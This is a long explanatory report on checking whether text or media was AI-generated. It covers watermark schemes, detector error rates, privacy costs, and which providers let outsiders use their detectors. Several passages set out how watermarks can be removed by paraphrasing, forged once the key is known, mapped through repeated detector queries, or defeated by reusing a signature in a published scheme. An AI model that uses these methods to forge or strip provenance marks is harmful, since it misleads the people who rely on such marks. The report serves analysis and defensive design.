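# Checking whether content was made by AI: privacy and who controls the detectors

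## What does it take to check whether something was made by AI?

AI provenance checking means finding out whether a text, image, recording or video came from an AI system. The companies that run AI models (the providers) increasingly make this possible by marking what their models produce. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a notice from Claude's developer, Anthropic, states that European Union law has required such marks since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems, and that about 190 signatories have joined a code of practice on how to apply them. In text, the mark is a watermark, a statistical signal in the choice of words that readers cannot see. A detector is the software or service that tests for it. Most detectors need a secret key, which the provider keeps.

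Suppose a law firm holds a confidential memo and wants to know whether a chatbot wrote it. If the chatbot was Claude, the memo may well carry a watermark; Artificial Lawyer's *Claude’s Watermarks and their Legal Sector Impact* (2026) warned firms that anything they produce with AI output in it "will show up as such". But the only detector that can read this watermark belongs to Anthropic, which in early December 2026 was still running it as a private preview for selected kinds of organisation, according to its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. If Anthropic let the firm in, the firm would have to send a privileged document to the company whose product it is asking about, and could not test the reply. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a more private detector, identifies these as two separate problems, that the provider sees the text and that the checker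 (the person or organisation that wants to know) cannot verify the result.

### Four ways to check

Reading a watermark is one of four ways to establish where content came from. The simplest is signed metadata, a record of origin that the provider attaches to a file and signs digitally. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls for providers to include a signed, time-stamped record wherever the file format has room for one. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the only technology that fits this description is C2PA, an open standard whose records are called Content Credentials. Checking such a record requires no secret information and no contact with the provider. But plain text has no place to store a record, so text copied out of a PDF loses any record the PDF held. A screenshot of a picture also lacks the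 original file's record.

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives copying and pasting. It is the only mark the Code requires for plain text, and only when the text is longer than 200 tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. To check for a watermark, the checker needs the key or the cooperation of whoever holds it.

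A provider can also keep a log of everything its models have written and look the memo up. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes how. The provider converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its wording or meaning, and stores the list. It converts a submitted text in the same way, finds the most similar entry in the log and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In logs of 15 million outputs, this search found 97% of machine-paraphrased passages in one collection and 80% in another, at a false positive rate of 1%. For a log search or a style test, the false positive rate is the share of human writing wrongly attributed to AI; for a watermark detector, it is the share of unmarked content wrongly reported as marked. The search found fewer than a quarter of the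 paraphrases when passages were 20 tokens long, and its detection rate levelled off at about 50 tokens.

Only the provider can search its log, although a 2023 survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, raised the possibility that parties to a lawsuit might request access. The EU Code makes both logging and fingerprinting optional. Fingerprinting reduces content to a condensed descriptor, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Logging also creates a privacy problem, because the provider has to keep what its models wrote for every customer.

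Finally, classifiers look for the style of AI writing. They need no mark, key or help from the provider, but for years they worked poorly. Krishna and colleagues found that GPTZero, an early commercial classifier, caught fewer than 15% of AI texts even before any paraphrasing. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues still called such tools inconsistent and noted that they may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often.

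For English prose that assessment is now out of date. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers and general-purpose models on some 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a written instruction, detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts, as did Pangram 4.1, a commercial classifier. Among 9,687 English documents of reliable human authorship, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary web pages, with an earlier version of Pangram flagging 2 of 20,100 pages from a control period. Detection is less reliable for mixed writing. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose, the best general models in the first study were right about the prose only around 80% of the time. *AI-written admissions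 essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were also counted.

So the law firm could reasonably start with a classifier, but it would still be sending the memo to an outside company, and the answer would depend on how closely the memo resembles AI-written text. An error rate measured on student essays and web pages may not hold for legal memos. A watermark detector looks for a pattern that someone without the key could produce only by chance, and the probability of that can be calculated.

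### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then drawing one at random. In Anthropic's example, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and", and a random number determines which one the model writes. A watermark makes these draws depend on a key.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the scheme on which much later work builds. With a secret key, it runs as follows:

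1. The model computes a score for every token that could come next.
2. A function combines the key with the preceding token, or the preceding few, and returns a number that looks random.
3. That number sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list takes up a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, for example half.
4. The model adds a bonus to the score of every green token and then draws as usual.

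The lists change with the preceding tokens, so no word is always green. The bonus makes green words more likely to be chosen when several words would fit, but it has almost no effect when one word is nearly certain. For example, "Obama" will appear after "Barack" even when it is on the red list.

The detector does not need the model. It takes the text and the key, rebuilds the lists at each position and counts the green tokens. Call the count g and the number of tokens n. Someone who writes without the key lands on green at the rate γ, which gives γn green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(nγ(1−γ)). The detector's score is the distance from that average in standard deviations:

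z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

In a 200-token passage with γ = 0.5, unmarked text would average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If the detector counts 140, then z = 40/7.07 ≈ 5.66, and the chance of unmarked text scoring that high is below one in 100 million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested reporting a watermark when z exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000 and, at this length, requires at least 129 green tokens. In their tests on a small open model, marked passages of 200 tokens averaged about 160 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was repeating text from its training data.

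The score grows with the square root of the length, so a short passage is harder to detect. A passage of 50 tokens with the same 70% share of green has 35 green tokens and a z of only 2.83, too low to report. Mixing marked text with unmarked text also lowers the score. If a lawyer pastes the 200 marked tokens from the example into a memo of 1,000 tokens and writes the rest by hand, the expected count is 540 green tokens and z falls to about 2.5. A detector can test the memo passage by passage to recover the signal, but every extra test adds a chance of a false positive. Rewriting the marked text weakens the signal more. In the experiments of Krishna and colleagues, a paraphrasing model at its strongest setting cut detection of a green-list watermark from 100% to 57%, at a false positive rate of 1%.

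At a false alarm rate of 1%, a firm that checks 10,000 human-written documents should expect about 100 false alarms, against 0.3 at the threshold of z = 4. In legal use, each false alarm can amount to a wrongful accusation. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a newer text watermark, raises this concern about how detectors set their thresholds. The calculated rate also assumes that the writer does not know the key and that the tokens count as separate trials. A document that repeats "Barack Obama" forty times could score high by accident, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated phrase only once.

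SynthID-Text is the Google DeepMind scheme that marks Gemini's output, and Anthropic based Claude's watermark on it. It replaces the green bonus with a knockout tournament. In a version described by Dathathri and colleagues, the model draws eight candidate tokens from its ordinary probabilities. The key and the last few tokens determine several scoring functions, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1. The candidates are compared in pairs under the first function, and the higher score wins. The winners are then compared under the next function, and so on until one token remains. The detector averages these scores over the whole text. In this form, the tournament leaves each word's probability unchanged on average over the random seeds, whereas a green list makes green words more likely. Like the green list, it is weak on short or predictable text.

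According to Anthropic, a positive watermark result would tell the law firm that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a law firm's note to other lawyers, goes further and warns that a brief sent to Claude solely for proofreading may carry the same type of signature as one that Claude drafted. That warning seems right for translation or heavy restyling. It is probably too strong for light proofreading, because the watermark can be only in the words that Claude changed, and Anthropic expects a handful of corrections to be too few to be detected.

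A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the memo may be too short for the mark to be detected, or a person may have rewritten it. Another provider's chatbot would use a different key, so a firm that wants to rule out chatbots in general needs an answer from every provider, and even that would not rule out a model that adds no mark.

### Keys, signatures and hashes

In a green-list scheme, the model uses a key to place the watermark and the detector uses the same key to find it. Cryptographers call such a key symmetric. Anyone who receives the key to test texts can also forge the watermark by writing a text full of green tokens, which would then appear to come from the provider's model. They can also see which words to change to remove a real watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described an open version of their detector, which social media platforms could run themselves, and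 a private version with a secret key, which runs behind the provider's own service. They favoured neither outright. Keeping the key secret makes the watermark harder to remove, but everyone else then has to rely on the provider's service to check a text.

Public-key cryptography lets signing and checking use different keys. The owner generates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The two are mathematically related, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To make a digital signature, the owner uses the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature, but that key doesn't let them forge one.

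Signatures rely on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. To sign a file, the provider hashes it and signs the hash with a private key. The checker hashes the file again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the new hash. If it does, the file has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it.

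Sending a hash in place of the text would not fully protect the law firm's memo, because anyone who can guess the text can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. A watermark detector could not use the hash anyway, since it has to examine the tokens in order. An ordinary hash also would not find a lightly edited text in a log. Fingerprints for that purpose have to stay similar when the content changes slightly, so they inevitably reveal something about it.

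Private detection often uses a pseudorandom function, which is in effect a hash with a secret key mixed in. Its outputs look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can always reproduce them. The private version of the green-list scheme uses such a function to generate its lists, so a detector has to evaluate the keyed function on the checker's text. This is difficult because the text and the key belong to different parties.

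A signature avoids this difficulty but can't serve as a mark in prose, because a single edit breaks it. A watermark survives some editing, but it usually requires the same secret key for embedding and detection. Much of the research on opening up detectors tries to combine the strengths of both.

### What a check gives away, and what it takes on trust

A check can expose four different things, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

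The most obvious thing a check requires is the content itself. If someone sends a memo to a detection service, the operator may store it or have to produce it in a later dispute. Checking against a provider's log of past outputs can also expose other customers' content. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that, because their method compares submissions with every customer's output and answers yes or no, an outsider could submit a guess and learn whether the model had written something similar for someone else.

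A provider that lets people query its detector risks exposing its key, because each answer reveals a little about which words are green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that an attacker mapping every list by brute force would have to submit V^(1+h) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size and h is the number of previous tokens that determine each list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is a conceivable 2.5 billion tokens when h = 1, but an unfeasible 3 × 10²³ or so when h = 4. These figures are upper limits on the effort needed, since brute force is the crudest attack. They also advise providers to watch for users who submit many small variations on one text.

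Checking a text can also expose its author's identity, which is a less obvious loss of privacy. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat, but the prose itself may reveal who wrote it. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 some 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them, with no list of candidates and no web search. This works for people who have published a lot online. Another Claude model named the right author for fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing. So if a law firm partner writes a well-read blog, deleting the partner's name from a memo before sending it to an AI company does little to hide who wrote it.

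A query from a known account on a known date can also reveal that a firm is investigating a document, whatever the document contains. Encryption does not entirely prevent such leaks. The protocol of Luan and colleagues hides the text from the detection service, but the service can still see the number of keyed evaluations, which roughly indicates the text's length.

The person checking has to trust the provider's answer, because they cannot redo the calculation without the key. The provider may prefer one result, for instance if the text has embarrassed it. Outsiders even have trouble confirming that a model is watermarked. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to confirm this for Claude using only prompts and responses. Ten initial set-ups of a published test found no sign of a watermark in a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test did find a shift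 of the expected kind, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, in a pattern that broke rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand, so the verdict under those rules was "inconclusive". A similar shift appeared in a sibling model after Anthropic began to watermark it, which makes a watermark the likelier explanation but does not prove it.

A detector can calculate its result correctly and still mislead about where a text came from. Luan and colleagues point out that a positive result is evidence that the text came from the provider only if the key has stayed inside the provider's systems and nobody has used the detector's answers to construct a text that tests positive.

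The checker also has to trust the service to answer at all. Luan and colleagues designed their protocol so that the service cannot pass off a false result, because each reply comes with a proof that the checker can verify. But the service can still decline to reply, and cryptography cannot force it to answer. As long as the detector needs a secret key, whoever holds the key decides whose questions to take.

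## What do AI companies let outsiders check today, and why do they hold back?

In early December 2026, anyone can check a picture or a sound recording for the marks of several large AI companies, but very few people can check a text. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer these main tools:

| Tool | Who can use it | What it accepts | Whose marks it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector (Google) | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao |
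| OpenAI Verify | Anyone | Images, audio | OpenAI |
| textGrain detector (OpenAI) | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Text | OpenAI |
| Claude Content Checker (Anthropic) | Anyone | Files with signed metadata | Anthropic |
| Claude watermark detector (Anthropic) | Listed kinds of organisation, selected enterprises | Text | Anthropic |

### Pictures, video and sound

Google has given outsiders the most access. Its SynthID Detector website tests files for SynthID, a family of watermarks that includes SynthID-Text. When Google launched an early version in 2025, it admitted few people. Its *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to apply from a corporate email address. Google opened the site to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to Kohli (2026) in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content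 globally*. A Google representative told Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, that users still need to log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

When a user uploads an image, video or audio file to Google's SynthID Detector, the tool reports whether it detected a watermark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) describes the terms. Google deletes the upload after returning the result but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours. It also limits the number of checks per day and bans bulk checking by software. Users cannot confirm the deletion, so someone with a confidential photograph has to trust Google to delete it.

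The site finds marks that Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao put in their output, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says Apple will follow soon. Most checkers cover much less. The Gemini app looks only for Google's watermark, and OpenAI's website looks only for signals from OpenAI's tools. *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) says that if a hundred companies ran the same open model and each marked its output with its own key, a person checking a suspicious post would have to try a hundred different systems.

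Google has published no accuracy figures for the site. It warns in its FAQ that heavy editing or compression can hide a mark, and that in very rare cases the tool reports a mark in a file that never had one. A 2025 paper by DeepMind researchers, which Rijo cites, gives the nearest published figure. They tested SynthID-O, a variant of the image watermark for outside partners, against a range of alterations, and under the worst of them the detector found 99.72% of marked images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Google ran that test itself, and nobody has shown that the public site performs as well.

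OpenAI Verify accepts images and audio. OpenAI has attached signed metadata to some of its images since 2024, and in May 2026 it also began adding SynthID. According to an OpenAI help page, developers can build the same check into their own software, and organisations that need more than the standard number of checks can apply for a higher limit. So OpenAI permits automated checking, which Google bans on its portal.

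Anthropic's free Claude Content Checker reads the Content Credentials that Claude attaches to files. Any tool that supports C2PA can also read them, as Anthropic points out, so the company has little to guard.

Many other companies offer less. In August 2026 the news site Indicator looked at thirteen companies whose products generate images, video or audio, including Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney and ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector correctly identified every test item. Public detectors can therefore be poor, but Indicator could discover this only because the tools were public.

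### Text

Google's portal does not accept text, although Google watermarks what Gemini writes. OpenAI and Anthropic both run text detectors and choose who may use them.

OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for users in the European Union over the following weeks. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text is unmarked by default. Developers in any country can switch the watermark on for some of OpenAI's models. If ChatGPT wrote the law firm's memo in New York, the detector would therefore probably find no watermark, however well it worked.

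Xiang Li, the technical paper's first author, explained the method in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose the model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". In a simplified version, half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance. But any single key favors one of the words, and a detector with that key can add up these biases over a whole passage.

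In some earlier watermarks, the key and the preceding words fully determine the next word, so a user who asks the same question twice may get much the same answer. textGrain leaves part of the choice to chance, and its designers limit how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up. The more it uses, the stronger the signal and the less varied the text. Part of the detector's weakness therefore comes from OpenAI's choice to keep the text varied.

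Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use OpenAI's detector, and the company decides case by case. They get a yes or no about OpenAI's own mark, and learn nothing about who generated the text or what that person typed into the chatbot.

Anthropic marks text worldwide. Its detector is open to "eligible organizations", such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Anthropic also admits selected enterprises that have to check marks on their own Claude output to comply with EU law. A law firm that wants to test a memo from the other side of a dispute fits neither description. Anthropic does not state on its help page how long it keeps submitted texts.

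In August, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would release a free detection service so that anyone could check, according to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026). On 20 November, Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test for the watermark. Anthropic now promises to expand access "over time" but gives no date.

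### Are text detectors too unreliable for the public?

OpenAI's stated reason for keeping the text detector off the public web was "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Its own tests support the concern. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token (roughly 150-word) psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rates were "substantially lower" in mathematics, where a writer has less freedom in choosing words.

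Editing lowers the detection rate more. In a separate test on 400-token texts, which 樊 reports, the detector found 92% of the marked texts before any changes, 66% after OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after 25% were replaced. Real editing also involves cutting, reordering and adding sentences, so these rates may not hold for a memo that a lawyer has revised. They may not hold for other languages either. Li warned that settings tuned on English would need recalibrating for Chinese.

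The chance that a flagged text is watermarked depends on how common watermarked text is among the texts checked. Suppose a university tests 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, and 100 of them carry the watermark. At the rates above, the detector flags 80 of the watermarked answers and 1% of the other 900, which adds 9 false alarms. About one in ten of the 89 flagged answers did not come from the model.

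Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 answers carry the watermark. The detector flags 8 of them, along with about 10 of the 990 unmarked answers, so more than half of the flagged students are innocent. In general, if p is the share of texts that carry the mark, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of positive results that are correct is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Editing makes this worse, because t falls while f stays the same. If the 100 marked texts have 400 tokens each and people have replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms, the detector finds 17 of them and still raises 9 false alarms. A negative result is then almost worthless, because it only lowers the chance that a text is marked from 10% to about 8.5%.

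Brookings, a US think tank, thinks even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for uses such as education. Correct results can also do harm. CEPA, a policy institute, worries that employers, publishers and recruiters will treat a watermark as proof of cheating, no matter how much of the work a person did. In 2024, OpenAI was holding back an earlier text watermark partly out of a similar concern that it might hurt people who used its models for benign purposes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*.

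These are good reasons to use a detector cautiously, but weaker reasons to restrict it to approved organisations, because its error rates are the same whoever uses it. Anthropic's list includes educational organisations and law enforcement, whose false alarms can do some of the worst harm. Vetting helps if approved users are better at handling an uncertain result. That is plausible for a fact-checker, who usually has other evidence and is looking at one document, but less so for a university checking 1,000 essays. A provider could also make approved users agree never to act on a positive result alone, which would be hard to enforce with the general public.

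The provider also chooses the 1% rate. It can require stronger evidence before its detector reports a mark, but the detector will then miss more marked text. A rough estimate of this tradeoff assumes that the detector's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for marked and unmarked text. If the detector finds 95% of marked passages at a 1% false positive rate, the average marked passage then scores about 4 standard deviations above the average unmarked one. If OpenAI raised its threshold from 2.33 to 4 standard deviations, the level Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested for their scheme, the expected number of false alarms among 900 unmarked texts would fall from 9 to about 0.03. The detector would still find about half of the marked 400-token passages and a fifth of the 200-token ones.

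Real scores will not fit this model exactly. But a detector that misses half of the marked text and almost never flags unmarked text seems fit for public use, as long as people understand what a negative result means.

Keeping the detector closed also doesn't stop people from accusing each other of using AI, because they can use commercial classifiers, the best of which now do well on English prose. A watermark test would be useful mainly as a second opinion. A classifier tends to go wrong when a person writes like a machine, while a watermark detector mostly goes wrong by chance. If these errors are independent, a watermark test with a 1% false positive rate would clear 99 out of 100 people whom a classifier had wrongly flagged and whose text carries no mark. It would also fail to confirm many correct accusations, so a university could not treat every negative result as proof of innocence.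 However, a verdict from the company that made the model may carry more authority than a classifier's, and people may be slower to question it.

For Claude's detector, outsiders cannot do any of these calculations. The Next Web reports that the technology site Ars Technica asked Anthropic in August for any testing on false positives and false negatives, and that the company's reply did not address the question. Anthropic's help page still gave no error rates in early December. This is the hardest part of the present arrangement to defend, because publishing an error rate does not reveal the key and would help every approved user decide how much weight to give a result. OpenAI has published error rates while keeping its detector closed. It also plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let researchers measure the method's error rates on their own models with their own keys.

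### Would a public detector help people defeat the watermark?

The security argument is about two different things, the key and the detector's answers.

AI companies have a conclusive reason to keep the key secret, at least for the watermarks they use now, because anyone who holds the key can also forge or remove the mark. If OpenAI published its key, a positive result would soon mean very little. But neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI thinks that disclosing the method compromises the watermark. Google DeepMind has published SynthID-Text, and OpenAI intends to release textGrain.

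A detector's answers can also help an attacker, even when the key stays secret, because they show whether an attempt to remove or forge a watermark is working. Removing a watermark lets someone pass off AI text as human. Forging one can be worse for the provider and third parties, since it could make a company appear responsible for a defamatory sentence that its model never generated.

Providers and researchers have long treated this as a sufficient reason to keep detectors private, but until recently nobody had measured how much a detector adds to the risk. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Meta, measured it by comparing attackers who had no detector, attackers who could see a yes-or-no answer, and attackers who could see detailed scores. Detailed scores made both removal and forgery much easier. A yes-or-no answer helped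 somewhat with removal and hardly at all with forgery. One reason it didn't help more with removal is that removal is already easy, since having another model rephrase the text often destroys the mark. The paper concludes that a public detector carries "a real but bounded liability", and questions whether providers need to keep detectors fully private.

The results suggest that what the detector reveals matters more than who uses it, but the experiments used small open models and texts of a few hundred tokens, mostly with Meta's own watermark, TextSeal. Claude's and ChatGPT's watermarks may respond differently, and a determined attacker with months of access might do better than the attacks in the paper.

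This conflicts with what honest users need. Brookings recommends tools that return a probability, because people can then weigh it against other evidence. The law firm would reasonably treat a borderline result differently from an overwhelming one, but a plain "yes" could mean either. However, the extra detail also helps attackers most. A provider could reasonably give the public a yes or no and reserve the scores for people it has vetted.

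OpenAI is currently stricter. It vets its detector's users and tells them only whether it found a mark. Vetting adds less protection if the answer gives away so little. Vetting does let OpenAI cut off anyone who misuses the detector, but ordinary accounts would allow that too.

Google's portal takes the less restrictive approach. People could try to use its answers against the image watermark in the same way, but Google opened it anyway, with a login, a daily limit and a ban on bulk checking. These rules make it harder to ask the many questions an attacker is likely to need, and Google does not have to decide who deserves an answer. Text could justify tighter limits, and the risk of forgery is a better reason for them than the risk of removal. Anyone can easily rewrite text, and if that already removes the watermark, a detector gives them little further help. OpenAI also has separate problems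 with errors on text.

The login reduces users' privacy. A journalist who tests a leaked recording, for example, may not want Google to know about it. Simons objected instead that people without an account at one of three large technology companies cannot use the site.

### Commercial interests and the privacy of writers

A provider may also have a business reason to hold back. In 2024, when OpenAI was deciding whether to release its earlier text detector, a global survey it had commissioned found that people favoured an AI detection tool by four to one. But the prospect of such a detector deterred almost one in three ChatGPT users in an internal survey, according to van der Watt in *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector*. Users who want to hide their use of a chatbot could move to one whose text is harder to detect.

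EU law has since weakened this argument by requiring competing providers to mark their text. But providers still have an incentive to restrict detection, because a mark that almost nobody can read puts off fewer customers than one that every employer can read. No public evidence shows that this is why OpenAI or Anthropic restrict their detectors today. Even if it were, it would not justify a secret key or a closed detector, because marking is supposed to override customers' wish to go undetected.

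A more respectable reason for holding back, which the companies seldom mention, is the privacy of people who write with AI. With a public text detector, an employer could test every email its staff send, and a recruiter could test every cover letter. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, quoted in The Next Web, objected to Claude's watermark on the grounds of "data retention and your right to private thoughts free of a digital trail". Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, so it reveals less than his objection suggests. But someone who already knows who wrote a letter could use a detector to learn that a chatbot helped.

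Restricting the detector to certain kinds of organisation protects writers from mass screening, which is probably a better argument for vetting than security is. But a daily limit would also prevent most mass screening, and employers can already screen letters with a classifier.

Critics of closed detection worry more about who controls it than about how many people have access. The investor Bill Gurley argued that if only Anthropic can read the watermark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". That is a fair description of a dispute over whether Claude wrote something, because Anthropic would hold the only evidence from the watermark, decide who may ask for it and announce the result. Admitting more organisations would widen who may ask, but Anthropic would still hold the evidence and announce the result, so an approved newspaper would have to take the answer on trust just as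 the public would.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, proposed the approach behind Claude's watermark in 2022. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that he was "gratified" that the EU had passed its law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools. The EU's Code of Practice makes free public detection the default but allows restricted access for text, as Verfassungsblog (2026) explains. The companies can cite this exception in their defense, but it does not settle whether the restrictions are wise.

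The risk that people will forge or remove watermarks is the only reason for restricting text detectors that requires a secret key, and it requires one only for the kind of watermark now in use.

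## Can everyone be given a detector without being able to forge the mark?

With the watermarks now in use, no, because anyone who holds the detection key can also forge the mark. Under the green-list scheme, they could write a defamatory paragraph of 200 tokens themselves and then swap synonyms until about 30 more tokens are green, which is enough to pass the detector's threshold. (Each swap also changes the list for the next word, but a short program can keep track of that.)

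Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* that a provider may want to use its mark both to confirm what its model wrote and to refute accusations about text the model did not write. If anyone can add the mark, it serves neither purpose, because the provider cannot disprove a false accusation and can dismiss a true one by claiming the mark was forged.

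A public detector therefore needs a watermark with two keys, a public one that lets anyone run the detector and a private one that is required to produce text that passes. Digital signatures do this for files. Fairoze and colleagues hide a signature in the text itself, and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) calls their scheme the first publicly detectable one. VOW and a similar proposal, PVMark, keep the key secret and change how the provider answers requests to check text. Other researchers release a trained neural network as the detector.

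### Spelling out a signature in prose

A language model can usually continue a text in many acceptable ways, so a provider can generate several continuations and keep one with a property it wants. Fairoze and colleagues use this freedom as follows:

1. The model writes an opening stretch of text in the usual way.
2. The provider's software hashes the opening and signs the hash with the private key. The signature is a string of 328 bits, each a 0 or a 1.
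3. The model writes a short block of text, and the software hashes the block down to a single bit. If that bit equals the first bit of the signature, the block stays. If not, the model writes a different block, and keeps trying until one matches.
4. The model does the same for every other bit, until the blocks together spell out the whole signature.

A hash gives 0 and 1 about equally often, so this method, called rejection sampling, takes two tries per block on average. The software also scrambles the signature with a second hash of the opening, so that the bits look random and the choice of blocks follows no visible pattern.

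The detector hashes the opening, then hashes each later block to read the bits. It unscrambles the bits and uses the public key to test whether they form a valid signature on the opening. It needs neither the model nor a secret. If the start of the signed part is unknown, the detector can try every starting point.

Sometimes only one next word is likely. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex", and if "Rex" hashes to the wrong bit, the model is unlikely to produce a word that hashes to the right one. Fairoze and colleagues handle this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the detector can repair a few wrong ones. After a set number of failed tries, the software accepts the block that comes closest to matching and moves on. In their experiments, 32 extra bits allowed for two such errors.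 The main benefit was speed, because the model no longer spent a long time searching for a block it was very unlikely to generate.

A positive result from this detector is much stronger evidence than one from a statistical watermark, because ordinary human text practically never contains a valid signature by accident. In the earlier example of 1,000 student answers, where false alarms could outnumber correct results, this detector would produce practically no false alarms.

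### How long the text has to be

The price is length. With error correction, the software has to place 360 bits. A block can also carry more than one bit, but the number of tries then grows quickly, since a block has to match b bits at once and does so only once in 2^b tries. For blocks of 16 characters, plus an opening of the same size, the arithmetic is:

| Bits per block | Blocks | Length in characters | Average tries per block |
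|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 5,776 | 2 |
| 2 | 180 | 2,896 | 4 |
| 4 | 90 | 1,456 | 16 |
| 8 | 45 | 736 | 256 |

At about four and a half characters per token, the first two rows come to roughly 1,300 and 650 tokens. Fairoze and colleagues tested both settings and report about 1,000 tokens for each, and about 2,000 with blocks of 32 characters. They did not test the last two rows. Eight bits per block would shorten a signature to about 160 tokens, but the model would repeatedly need hundreds of good ways to write the next three or four tokens, which it doesn't have in most prose.

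So one signature takes roughly 750 words. Most emails and many chatbot answers are shorter, and the detector finds nothing in them. By comparison, OpenAI's textGrain detected about 80% of 200-token psychology passages. In their experiments, Fairoze and colleagues kept the model from stopping until it had finished the signature, which a commercial chatbot could not reasonably do.

A copied excerpt has to be even longer, because it may start in the middle of one signature and stop in the middle of the next. Only an unbroken stretch of twice the minimum length, about 1,500 words, is certain to contain a complete signature.

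Editing does more damage, because in the full algorithm each block's hash also depends on all the blocks before it. If a lawyer changes one word halfway through, every later hash changes too, and about half of the remaining 180 bits come out wrong. The error-correcting code in the experiments can repair only two, which is enough for "Tyrannosaurus Rex" but not for an edit like this. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend the scheme only for long texts where nobody is trying to remove the mark.

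The signature's effect on quality is less clear. GPT-4 Turbo scored the completions from 0 to 100, and the average for every method, including unmarked text, fell between 27 and 40. This is some evidence that the signature does little harm, but the underlying model, Mistral 7B, wrote so poorly in this test that modest damage might not have shown up.

### What the signature covers

The unforgeability guarantee is also limited, because the signature covers only the opening of the text and not the later blocks that encode the signature. The published algorithm therefore seems to let an attacker reuse a signature with new text. The attacker takes a genuine output, keeps its opening and extracts the signature's bits from the blocks that follow. They then use any language model to write new text after that opening, choosing blocks whose hashes produce the same bits. The hash functions are all public,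 so the attacker can do this as easily as the provider, and the detector would accept the result.

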